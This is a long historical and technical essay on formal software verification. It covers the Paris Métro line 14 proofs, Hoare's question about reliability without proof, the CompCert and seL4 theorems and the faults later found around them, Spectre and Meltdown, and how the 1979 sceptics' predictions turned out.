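A chip's design can be proved correct before the chip is made. AMD, Intel's main competitor, brought in J Moore and Matt Kaufmann of Computational Logic to help prove the division program of its K5 processor correct before the chip went on sale. AMD's David Russinoff later did the same for arithmetic circuits in the Athlon processor. AMD first ran about 80 million test cases on the logical version of the design to check that it behaved like the original. The proofs then revealed errors that the tests had missed. Intel hired John Harrison, who had written a new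 version of HOL, the system Cohn had used on VIPER. He proved division programs and other arithmetic correct for Intel's Itanium processor.

These verifiers had an excellent specification. The standard for computer arithmetic, IEEE 754, requires the result of a division to be the exact quotient, rounded to the nearest number the format can represent (or in another direction if the program asks for it). This requirement fits in one sentence and, unlike the specifications De Millo and colleagues had described, does not change from week to week. MacKenzie recounts, however, that manufacturers disagreed about what computer arithmetic should do, and that the standard was not finished until 1985, after a committee vote in 1980 and years of further procedure.

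### A Métro line without drivers

The clearest success for software in this period was line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software with the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial had devised.

With B, developers start with an abstract description of the system and the invariants it must preserve. One invariant might be that two trains never occupy the same section of track. For each operation, such as moving a train into a free section, the tool generates a statement to prove, namely that the operation preserves the invariant. The developers add detail in stages and prove that each stage agrees with the one before. The last stage is simple enough for a tool to translate into an ordinary programming language, in this case Ada. Dijkstra had recommended developing a program and its proof together in much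 the same way.

| Line 14 safety software | |
|---|---|
| Lines written in B | about 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada produced from them | about 86,000 |
| Statements to prove | about 27,800 |
| Proved without human help | about 92% |
| Human work on the other proofs | about 7 months for one person |
| Defects reported later in the proved code | none |

The last row covers both the tests run after the proofs were complete and years of passenger service. Matra had skipped the usual tests of individual modules. The defect record comes from the developers, but a serious fault on a busy city railway would have been hard to hide.

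The 27,800 proofs show that the code agrees with the formal description. Engineers used reviews and tests to judge whether that description was safe for a railway. The part of the world they had to describe was also unusually controllable, because the trains run on their own tracks and glass doors along the platforms keep people off the track. To guard against faults in the compiler and the processor, the system carried check codes along with its data and could stop the trains if the codes did not match.

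### Hoare's question

Most software had no such proofs, and by the mid-1990s it worked much better than its critics had expected. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, put the puzzle to a conference of people who worked on formal methods. Telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code and went through thousands of updates a year without collapsing. Hoare gave five explanations:

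- **Management.** Experienced engineers review requirements, designs and code, and a project cannot move to the next phase until the reviewers are satisfied.
- **Testing.** A failed test leads a good team to look for weaknesses in how it works, as well as in the program.
- **Debugging.** Users do much the same things over and over, so programmers soon find the errors on the paths that people actually use.
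- **Over-engineering.** Programs check their data again and again, and restart when something goes wrong. In one telephone system, such checks increased the average time between crashes from hours to months.
- **Programming methodology.** Languages with strict types and without arbitrary jumps make many mistakes impossible or easy to see.

The explanation about debugging implies that a mature system can still contain many rare errors. If its customers report 100 new errors a year, and each error is expected only once in 5,000 years, the code must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Correcting 100 a year would remove only a fifth of them in a thousand years. Hoare concluded that at some point it is better to leave such errors alone.

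This explains well why software full of errors can be useful, but it relies on people using the program in familiar ways. It does not apply to an attacker, who looks for unusual paths on purpose, or to a missile defence system that is used once. A rare error is tolerable in a telephone exchange because it usually just drops a call. Hoare himself said that some of these methods would not be adequate for air traffic control.

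Hoare also argued that proof had helped programmers indirectly. Research on proof had shown, for example, why programs without jumps are easier to reason about, and millions of programmers benefited from this without ever proving anything. He is probably largely right, but his paper offers no way to measure the effect. It draws on conversations with managers and programmers at IBM and elsewhere, and he admitted that companies often kept no official figures on time spent correcting errors.

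### Deaths by cause

For the claim that software was less deadly than people had feared, Hoare relied on an analysis by MacKenzie. He reported that it covered several thousand deaths, of which only about ten were due to software errors. The version that MacKenzie published has different numbers. It covers accidental deaths anywhere in the world up to the end of 1992 in which a computer played an important part:

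| Main cause | Deaths | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" | Iranian airliner shot down by the USS *Vincennes*, 290 |
| Physical faults and interference | 48 | Crashes of US military helicopters, 22 (disputed) |
| Software errors | 30 | Patriot missile failure at Dhahran, 28 |
| Too little information | 9 | – |

The other two deaths from software errors were patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot counted time in tenths of a second, and 1/10 has no exact binary form, so its clock values were too small by about 0.0001%. A software update corrected this error but missed one place. Two parts of the program then used slightly different times, and the difference grew as long as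 the system stayed on. After more than 100 hours it was about a third of a second, enough for the system to lose track of a fast missile.

Trying to prove that both parts used the same time would have exposed the missing correction. But the army had assumed that nobody would run the system for so long without restarting it. If the verifiers had assumed this too, they might have proved that the difference between the two times would always be small enough.

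In most of the other cases, a proof about the program would not have helped. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, staff adjusted radiation doses for the distance between the machine and the patient's skin. After 1982 the hospital's new planning software made this adjustment automatically, but the staff did not realize it and kept making it by hand as well. The software's calculations were correct, but about 1,000 cancer patients received too little radiation before anyone noticed in 1991, and tens of them probably died as a result. On the *Vincennes*, too, the computer correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. The ship's large display could not show altitude in real time.

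MacKenzie gives the total as 1,100 ± 1,000, so it is very imprecise. Most of the cases come from reports in the English-language press, and factory accidents often go unreported. Software errors are probably undercounted because, unlike a broken part, they leave no trace in the wreckage. Three air disasters account for 816 of the deaths, and another researcher might reasonably leave out some of these disasters. Even so, software errors would have to be many times more common than the count suggests to overtake the errors people make when they work with computers.

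The count does not show that proof was unnecessary, though. It leaves out the accidents that careful engineering had prevented, and before 1992 few computers directly controlled anything that people's lives depended on. Reviews and tests had kept deaths from software low in the systems of that time, but nobody could infer that they would do the same for a driverless railway.

### What was settled by 1999, and what people had stopped arguing about

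Line 14 showed that people could prove a large working program correct, and the division proofs showed that proofs could find errors that extensive testing had missed. After Kershaw's foreword, it was hard to claim that verifiers as a group were promising certainty about physical machines.

Charter's liquidation left the legal meaning of "proof" undecided. MacKenzie predicted that companies would eventually go to court even over rules of logic, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false, which some mathematicians reject. But he knew of nobody who had yet objected to a proof about a computer system because it used such a rule.

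After the Pentium bug cost Intel $475 million, chip companies had a financial reason to use verification tools, and the tools found bugs. The companies used them while philosophers still disagreed about whether people may believe a proof that nobody reads.

By 1996 the hope of proving ordinary commercial software correct had mostly faded. Few people were still trying, though nobody had shown that programs such as payroll systems were impossible to verify. That year Hoare advised researchers keen on proof to concentrate on the most critical parts of large systems, such as the code that coordinates simultaneous tasks or recovers from a partial failure. He thought it would be a major milestone if they could occasionally find a hidden error there before it caused a failure.

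## Verified compilers and kernels since 2000, and the faults found in them

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote in 1979 that the specification of a serious compiler or operating system fills volumes. In the 2000s, Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France proved most of CompCert, a C compiler, correct, and a group in Sydney did the same for most of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Many programs can depend on the same compiler or kernel, so a single proof can benefit all of them. Other researchers have since searched CompCert and several other verified systems for faults, and their work provides some evidence about where verified software goes wrong.

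### CompCert's theorem

A proof about a program's source text does not cover mistakes that the compiler adds. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explained that makers of safety-critical software sometimes dealt with this by switching off all optimizations and reading the generated instructions by hand. The paper appeared in July 2009 in *Communications of the ACM*, which had also published the 1979 and 1988 attacks on program verification.

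CompCert's theorem is about a program's observable behaviour. This consists of the inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Let S be a source program, M the compiled code, and B any behaviour other than going wrong. The theorem is that for every S, M and B:

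if the compiler turns S into M without reporting an error, and S has behaviour B, then M has behaviour B.

The correctness theorem allows the compiler to report an error for any source program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would therefore satisfy the theorem but be useless. The theorem does not cover source programs that go wrong, so users have to establish separately that theirs do not. It also does not cover running time or memory use.

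The compiler had 14 passes that translated a program through eight intermediate languages into PowerPC instructions. Each pass had its own proof. If every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole compiler. Maurer had said that large proofs could be built from small ones in this way.

For one difficult step, Leroy proved the correctness of a program that checks the result, not the program that produces it. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so the compiler has to decide which values can share one. An unproved program assigns values to registers, and a small proved program checks the assignment. Suppose the code calculates a, then b, then a + b. It needs both values for the addition, so the checker rejects any assignment that puts a and b in the same register. A bug in the unproved program can therefore stop the compilation but cannot lead to wrong code.

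The 2009 version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The proof made up 76% of these lines, the compiler's own algorithms 14%, and descriptions of the languages 10%, so each line of compiler needed more than five lines of proof. By 2011 the project had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years, according to Leroy's slides *Verifying a compiler* (2011). The compiled programs ran about 12% slower, on average, than programs compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its second optimization level.

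Leroy listed what people still had to trust:

- the formal descriptions of C and of the PowerPC instructions
- the unverified parts, which were the parser at the front and the assembler and linker at the end
- the tools that turned the Coq text into a compiler people could run
- Coq itself.

He worried least about Coq and thought the language descriptions were perhaps the most delicate item.

According to the CompCert project's news page, the project extended its proof to the parser in 2014 and the type checker in 2015. Version 3.17, released in February 2026, compiles almost all of the 2011 version of C for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. In March 2026 the project announced that CompCert had qualified for use on a computer in the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for the compiler they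 used.

### seL4's theorem

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can affect everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as controlling a disk to ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved as their main theorem that the C code refines an abstract specification, which means that the specification allows everything the C code does. They defined a relation between states of the running C code and states of the specification, then showed that whenever two states are related and the C code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which the states are again related.

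For example, suppose the specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the C code always runs the first program in a list. The relation would then include the condition that the list contains exactly the programs that are ready, so that the first one is always a permitted choice. Proving that nothing else in the kernel ever damages the list is the hard part. Klein and colleagues spent most of their effort proving more than 150 such invariants.

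It follows from the theorem and its proof that the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop and never follows a null pointer, whatever the programs running on it do, including malicious ones. All of this depends on assumptions. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the following were correct:

- the C compiler and the assembly code
- about 1,200 lines of C that start the system
- the management of the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data
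- the hardware.

They also wrote that verification "can never be absolute", which was Fetzer's thesis in 1988, and then described what they had proved.

| | CompCert in 2009 | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program | about 5,900 lines of Coq | 7,500 lines of C |
| Program, specifications and proof in the proof assistant | 42,000 lines of Coq | 200,000 lines of Isabelle (without the C code) |
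| Work | about 3 person-years | about 20 person-years for the proof, 2.2 for the kernel |

The figure of 7,500 lines comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Of the 20 person-years, 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for another similar kernel to take about six person-years.

They also counted the mistakes they found. Student projects and work on a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification started in earnest, and the verification exposed 144 more. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs in the algorithms or design. The two defect counts for the C code aren't a fair comparison of proof and testing, because the students were using the kernel for their own projects rather than looking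 for bugs.

Today the proofs cover versions of seL4 for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors. For some of these versions, according to the seL4 project, they also show:

- that the binary code, the instructions the processor actually runs, does what the C code describes
- that programs cannot change one another's data or learn one another's secrets without permission, provided that somebody has set up the system correctly
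- that a start-up program sets up the system as its written description requires.

The proof about the binary removes the C compiler from the trusted base. The seL4 researchers compiled the kernel with GCC and had their tools prove that the particular binary it produced matched the C code. Like CompCert's check on registers, this verifies a result without verifying the program that produced it. Compiling seL4 with CompCert, which looks simpler, would extend the seL4 proof to the binary only if both proofs gave the C code the same meaning. Heiser, who led the design of seL4, objected that CompCert's proof uses a different logic and that nobody could be certain that its assumptions about C matched those of the seL4 proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) quote him in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*.

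### Random programs against eleven compilers

For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. It was difficult to generate only programs with a single correct output, because the C standard of the time left 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and let the compiler choose in 52 more.

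"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes a three-year study in which researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, its main open-source rival. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. On one version of Linux, GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger.

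CompCert was one of the 11, and its bugs were in unusual places. Six caused it to produce wrong code without warning, and all six were in the unverified front end. One of them affected the expression

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true for every x. CompCert gave false because its front end treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

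Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for this number, which limits it to values from −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler rejected the code.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle part, which improves the program before the compiler produces the final instructions, despite using about six years of processor time to look. They had found many of the other compilers' bugs in that part. Lipton's own blog repeated the result in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

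CompCert probably had fewer bugs partly because it optimizes less than GCC and LLVM do. But even with all optimizations switched off, Csmith exposed two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM.

A more serious limit is that Csmith finds only the bugs its own programs can trigger. In July 2019 John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a crash or a mistranslation. LLVM's developers had fixed the bugs Csmith could find, but others may have remained. The same limit applies to the six years of testing on CompCert, because Csmith's programs at the time contained no recursion, unions or function pointers, for example. CompCert's proof covers programs with these features, so confidence that it compiles them correctly has to come from the proof rather than the tests.

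### The last step of the compiler

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the later faults of CompCert and of two modified versions. None was in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, where unproved code expands some instructions into several others and writes everything as text for the assembler.

These mistakes were mostly mundane. CompCert wrote the inputs of one rarely used multiplication instruction in the wrong order. A fork of CompCert wrote "and" where it should have written its negation, "nand". The code for copying a block of memory incorrectly checked whether two registers were the same, so CompCert could silently produce wrong code on four types of processor. Monniaux and Boulmé recommended systematic tests of each instruction, which would probably have caught such mistakes.

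A fork of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor had a fault in its formal description of one instruction. The instruction reads memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid, where an ordinary read would stop the program. The description also gave 0 for invalid addresses, but CompCert's memory model treats an address just past the end of a variable as invalid, while the processor allows a program to read the whole surrounding page of memory. At such an address the real chip returns whatever is stored there. All the proofs went through, and a later optimization that relied on the 0 could have been proved correct and still have produced wrong code. The developers corrected the description to allow any result. This is a model gap in the sense of the first section, and it arose because "invalid" meant one thing in CompCert's memory model and another on the processor.

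The proof checker, Coq, caused fewer problems. Developers have found an average of one critical bug a year in it. One let users prove a contradiction by defining a type with more than 255 cases. Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that anyone would trigger such a bug by accident, fail to notice, and end up with a wrong optimization that also passed the tests. They found no fault in CompCert that came from Coq or from the tool that turns Coq text into a running program. Researchers have worked hard to remove the checker and this tool from the trusted base, but Monniaux and Boulmé suspected that this was not the most pressing need.

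More recent fixes are similar. AbsInt's release notes for the September 2025 version, *CompCert v3.16*, list a fix for a mistake in reading certain compiler directives that come right after a comment. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (April 2025) reports a fix for a failure on ARM functions with many floating-point inputs. The compiler stopped with an error on those functions, as the theorem permits.

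The seL4 project reports a similar pattern. The kernel has been in use for over a decade, and since 2009 nobody has found a place where the verified C code departs from its specification. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions contain, such as the code that starts the system. They also found defects in versions without a proof, including the multiprocessor version. The comparison is useful because much the same people wrote all of this code, but the unverified code is closest to the hardware, which makes it harder to get right. Counting departures from the specification also misses cases where the specification was not what users wanted.

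### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when messages get lost or machines crash. The protocols for this are hard to implement correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and ran tests with network and disk faults.

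"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications.

Most of the shim bugs caused servers to crash or hang, and some lost data. Verdi, for instance, regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps left neither. The verified code relied on saved data surviving a crash.

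One of the eleven faults was in a function that Coq had generated from verified text. To list the updates that a slow server has missed, the function calls itself once for each update, and every unfinished call takes up memory. After more than 500,000 missed updates, the memory ran out and the server crashed. The function returns the right list on a machine with unlimited memory, which the proof assumes. Assuming unbounded integers had caused the same kind of problem in binary search.

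The specification bugs are harder to classify. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and asks again, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet did this correctly, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against repeated requests, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correctness did not include it. In Chapar, a test was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo, but it checked the post twice and never the photo, so it could not fail.

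The most alarming bug was in a tool that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool read the first message, which reported no errors, and ignored the next, which reported the crash. It would then have accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had imagined a programmer who takes the message "VERIFIED" on faith, and this bug would have misled such a programmer. The mistake was in an ordinary script that nobody had thought of as part of the proof, not in the checking itself.

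Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warned against comparing the total with that for the verified systems, because the unverified systems were much larger, did more and had far more users. The comparison of protocols is still suggestive, because the proofs covered the verified systems' protocols and the researchers had searched them especially carefully.

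The proofs also made testing easier. The code connecting the verified parts to everything else was typically only a few hundred lines, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this code, the specifications and the verifiers, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two weaknesses, Spectre and Meltdown, that between them affected most modern processors. Both come from speculation. A fast processor does not wait to find out whether a condition is true. It guesses, carries on, and undoes the work if the guess was wrong. Consider this piece of a program, which handles requests from somebody who should not see the rest of its memory:

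```
if x < n:
    y := b[a[x] * 4096]
```

The array a has n elements, and the condition is there to stop anyone from reading past its end. A Spectre attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends many requests with a valid x, so that the processor learns to guess that the condition is true.
2. The attacker then sends an x that is too large, chosen so that a[x] would be a secret byte, say 65.
3. The processor guesses wrongly, reads the 65, and then reads b at position 65 × 4096. This puts a copy of that element into the cache.
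4. The processor notices the mistake and restores all its variables, but it leaves the copy in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read b at each of the 256 possible positions. Position 65 × 4096 is faster than the others, so the secret is 65.

A valid proof can show that this program never reads past the end of the array a. The proof uses a description of the processor in which an instruction either executes or does not. Processor manuals describe instructions the same way, and the chips followed their manuals. These descriptions left out the cache and the time a read takes, because neither affects the results of a calculation.

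Meltdown was a more direct attack. For speed, operating systems usually kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space and relied on the processor to block access to it. The 2009 version of seL4 did this too. On many Intel processors, a program could speculatively read the kernel's memory before the processor blocked access, then recover the data from the cache.

Spectre and Meltdown do not make the kernel do anything its specification forbids, so they did not affect seL4's main theorem or its proof that programs cannot change each other's data. They matter more for the confidentiality proof, which rules out leaks through everything in its model, such as memory and registers, but does not model timing. The researchers had stated this limit when they published the proof in 2013, so the theorem was still true. But the attacks showed that timing leaks mattered much more than most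 people had thought.

seL4's developers added an option for Intel processors that removes most of the kernel's memory from the address space of ordinary programs, as other operating systems did. Heiser and colleagues also worked on a more general defence, which they call time protection. When the processor switches from one group of programs to another, the kernel clears the caches and the records used for guessing. It gives each group its own part of any cache they have to share, and it makes every switch take the same time.

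This works only if the processor has instructions that clear everything, and they found that common processors lacked them. They therefore called for a new contract between hardware and software that would cover timing, and helped add a suitable instruction to an open RISC-V processor. With such a contract, somebody could prove that the kernel clears everything the contract lists, but not that the list is complete, because that depends on the chip.

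Spectre is a better example of the gap Fetzer described than the overflow in binary search, because reading the manual more closely would not have revealed it. But Spectre arose from speculative execution, which engineers had designed deliberately, and not from a broken transistor, so a more detailed description of the design could have included speculation.

### Where the faults were

The two outside studies counted 24 faults in total, excluding a handful of crashes in CompCert. The table sorts them by which link in the chain failed. It lists the server that ran out of memory under the description of the machine, although Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a shim bug.

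| Link | CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | Three distributed systems (Fonseca and colleagues) | Examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved code that violates its theorem | 0 | 0 | None known in CompCert or seL4 |
| Specification | 0 | 2 | – |
| Unverified code around the proved part | 6 | 10 | Writing out "and" for "nand"; seL4's start-up code |
| Checker and other verification tools | 0 | 3 | About one critical bug a year in Coq |
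| Description of the machine | 2 | 1 | The KVX read instruction; Spectre and Meltdown |

Two thirds of the faults were in ordinary code that nobody had proved correct. This is encouraging for people who verify software, because they can often extend the proof to cover such code, as Leroy did with CompCert's front end. Specifications and descriptions of machines are harder to improve, since no checker can detect that something is missing from them.

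The zeros in the top row are partly a matter of definition. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the code cannot violate the theorem, so any failure must be somewhere else. But the zeros also show that the proof checkers worked well enough, and the descriptions of C and the other languages were accurate enough, for the proofs to hold up in practice, which was not obvious beforehand.

Twenty-four faults is also a small sample. Even if one fault in ten were in proved code, a random sample of 24 would include none of those faults about 8% of the time. The sample was not random either. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifiers. Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler and hardly tests how the compiler reads unusual source text. Neither study could have found a chip that wears out, so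 the absence of broken hardware from the table is no evidence against Fetzer. Specification faults may also be undercounted, because a missing requirement causes no crash and someone has to think of it before they can report it.

It is even less clear what the table implies for software not designed to be proved. CompCert used textbook methods from the early 1990s. seL4's designers kept interrupts off most of the time and left multiprocessors for later, because concurrent programs are much harder to reason about. They also moved decisions about allocating memory from the kernel into ordinary programs, so the kernel's proof had to show only that the mechanism works, not that anyone uses it sensibly. As Klein and colleagues acknowledged, the programs that make these decisions are still part of the trusted base and must be either verified separately or trusted without proof.

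## How the predictions of both sides turned out

Some predictions made in the dispute are definite enough to check. The sceptics mostly predicted that something would never happen, so a single counterexample can refute them, whereas the advocates mostly predicted that something would happen one day and set no date by which they could be proved wrong. The table therefore separates predictions that failed in principle, because somebody has since done what they ruled out, from predictions that still hold in practice for most software.

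Most of the sceptics' predictions come from the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues or from the letters about it in Communications of the ACM.

| Who and when | Prediction | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Millo and colleagues, 1979 | Verifications "will not play the same key role" as proofs do in mathematics | Most programmers still work without them | Right so far |
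| The same | A verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a large program | Proof tools accepted 115,000 lines of B for Paris Métro line 14 | Wrong in principle, right for most large programs |
| The same | "no comparable social process can take place among program verifiers" | Hundreds of people review and reuse one another's formal proofs | Wrong for mathematics and algorithms, mostly right for ordinary programs |
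| The same | "no reason to believe that verifying a modified program is any easier" | Two big changes to seL4 cost 17% and 32% of the earlier proof effort | Wrong |
| Lienhard, 1979 | Formal verification "probably never will work in the real programming world" | It works for some trains, aircraft and web browsers | Wrong in principle, right for most software |
| Abramson, 1979 | No major program in Euclid "would ever be verified by man, woman, child, beast, or machine" | Others verified a compiler, a kernel and a proof checker in other languages | Right about Euclid, wrong about similar languages |
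| Turner, 1979 | Automatic verifiers would be a "historical curiosity" | People still build and use them | Wrong |
| Designers of Euclid, quoted in 1979 | "runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs" | Verified code used up a server's memory and crashed it | Wrong |
| Maurer, 1979 | A change in the proof would be "bigger than the change in the program, but not that much bigger" | For seL4 this depended on the kind of change | Roughly right |
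| McCarthy, 1989 | "many contracts for programs will require computer aided formal verification" | A few security standards require it | Not yet, and he gave no date |
| Hoare, 2003 | A compiler "that guarantees correctness of a program before running it" | Dafny and similar tools come close, but few programmers use them | Largely built, not widely adopted |

### Abramson's four programs

Abramson wrote in his letter that he suspected nobody would ever verify a verifier, a compiler, a database system or an operating system in Euclid, and that one could substitute any other language "of similar intent". He seems to have been right about Euclid itself, since few people ever used it.

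On that reading he was wrong. CompCert is a compiler written in Coq's own language, which was designed for proofs. In 2010 Gregory Malecha, Greg Morrisett and colleagues published a small relational database system with a correctness proof in Coq, though few people would call it a major program. seL4 is only an operating system kernel, but its developers wrote it in C, which was not designed for proofs.

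The verifier was the most interesting of the four because Abramson had asked why anybody should believe a verifier that had checked itself, and whether such a check would ever finish. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that his point was "technically correct" but did not make verification meaningless.

McCarthy gave two answers in 1989. The first was that a verifier is a single program, so if many people are going to use it, getting it right is worth a lot of human work. The second was that it is worthwhile to run a verifier on its own specifications. He admitted that this proves nothing in principle, but thought a bug was unlikely to make the verifier wrongly confirm its own correctness. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a bug that lets users prove a contradiction lets them prove anything, including that the verifier is correct. But somebody would still have to trigger the bug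 during that particular proof, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

In 2006 John Harrison, who had verified arithmetic circuits for Intel, tried to use his own proof checker, HOL Light, to prove itself sound. He could not do this directly because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Instead, he used HOL Light to prove that its logic is consistent with the axiom that infinite sets exist removed. He also proved that the full logic is consistent, after adding an axiom about very large sets to the logic used for the proof.

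Candle, a version of HOL Light published in 2022, has a correctness proof that extends down to its machine code. Another proof checker, HOL4, checked that proof. Anyone who doubts Candle now has to doubt HOL4 or the proof's assumptions, so Abramson's regress remains, but a mistake would have to get past two separately written programs.

### What it costs to change a verified program

The best figures on changing a verified program come from Klein and colleagues, who reported in 2009 how changes to the seL4 kernel during development affected its proof.

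| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimizations | Small | Roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combined existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a week for one person |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or 32% of the effort up to then |
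| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original effort |

A reply capability is a permission to answer one message, and the kernel deletes it after use. The code for this was short, but the existing proof relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. Now the kernel was creating and deleting them in the middle of other operations. Some of the old invariants turned out to be false, so the researchers had to replace them and prove the new ones for the whole kernel.

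These figures refute the claim that verifying a changed program is no easier than starting again. They also fit Maurer's forecast fairly well. In the worst case, the share of the proof that changed was more than three times the share of the code that changed, but in the third row of the table it was smaller than the share of the code.

But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were thinking of software that changes every day, and the same figures are discouraging for such software. A payroll department that has to apply a new tax rule next month cannot wait for a proof that takes a person-year of work. The seL4 researchers could also choose which changes to make, which a company often can't do when its customers want something new.

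Rolph Recto, who calls himself a lay observer, thinks the 1979 paper was too pessimistic about verification but right to doubt that success with toy programs carries over to real ones (Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*). Measurements give this doubt some support. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and colleagues analysed about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other large verification projects, and found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement, counting the definitions it relied on. A statement ten times as big therefore needed about a hundred times as much proof, whereas ten separate small statements needed only ten times as much. Large proofs are manageable if people can divide the work into pieces with short contracts, as Maurer had assumed, but take far more work if they cannot.

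### Proof libraries as a test of the missing community

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) predicted that nobody would generalize, reuse or connect formal proofs the way mathematicians do with theorems. Maurer hoped people would, and he imagined a computer-checked compendium of mathematics comparable to the 70-volume handbook of inorganic chemistry that chemists used.

Two libraries have come fairly close to what he described. The Archive of Formal Proofs, which opened in 2004, collects proofs written for Isabelle. By 2025 it had more than 800 entries from several hundred authors. Many entries build on earlier ones, and the maintainers keep the entries working with each new version of Isabelle. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, started in 2017 and had well over a million lines by 2025. Other contributors review each addition and often ask for a more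 general theorem or a shorter proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought these activities could not happen.

They could still object that the libraries contain the wrong kind of proof. Mathlib is almost entirely mathematics, and much of the computer science in the Archive concerns algorithms, for which they had made an exception in their reply to Maurer. Nobody has built a library of proofs about the report-writing programs they mentioned in that reply. Their prediction was wrong about formal proofs in general, but it has held up much better for the ordinary programs they cared about.

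The people who verify software are also rather scattered. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) described them as "a few tiny bands foraging in the Steppe" who used the same terms in different ways.

### How much ordinary software is verified

Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary software has a correctness proof, but it must be tiny by lines of code. The Linux kernel passed 40 million lines in 2025, more than 5,000 times the size of seL4's verified C code in 2009. In slides for the British Computer Society, Bowen described formal methods as "still little used in practice", except for safety and security.

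Verified code is a small share of all software by lines, but most people who browse the web run some without knowing it. Firefox has included verified cryptographic code since 2017, and Chrome since 2018. This code is a good candidate for proof because it is short, rarely changes, and has an exact mathematical specification.

For other software, the main obstacle is cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculated that the seL4 proof took half a person-day per line of the kernel. If a day's work costs $800, that is $400 a line, or $40 million for a 100,000-line program. A similar project could reuse many of the tools and would cost less, but for most programs a proof would still cost far more than the expected damage from bugs. Kleppmann added that this damage usually falls on users, not the company that wrote the program, which gives the company even less reason to pay for a proof.

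De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave a different explanation. They thought the specifications of real software were hopelessly messy, and making proofs easier to produce would not change that. If the effort of producing proofs was the main obstacle, their practical forecast could fail quite quickly once that effort became small.

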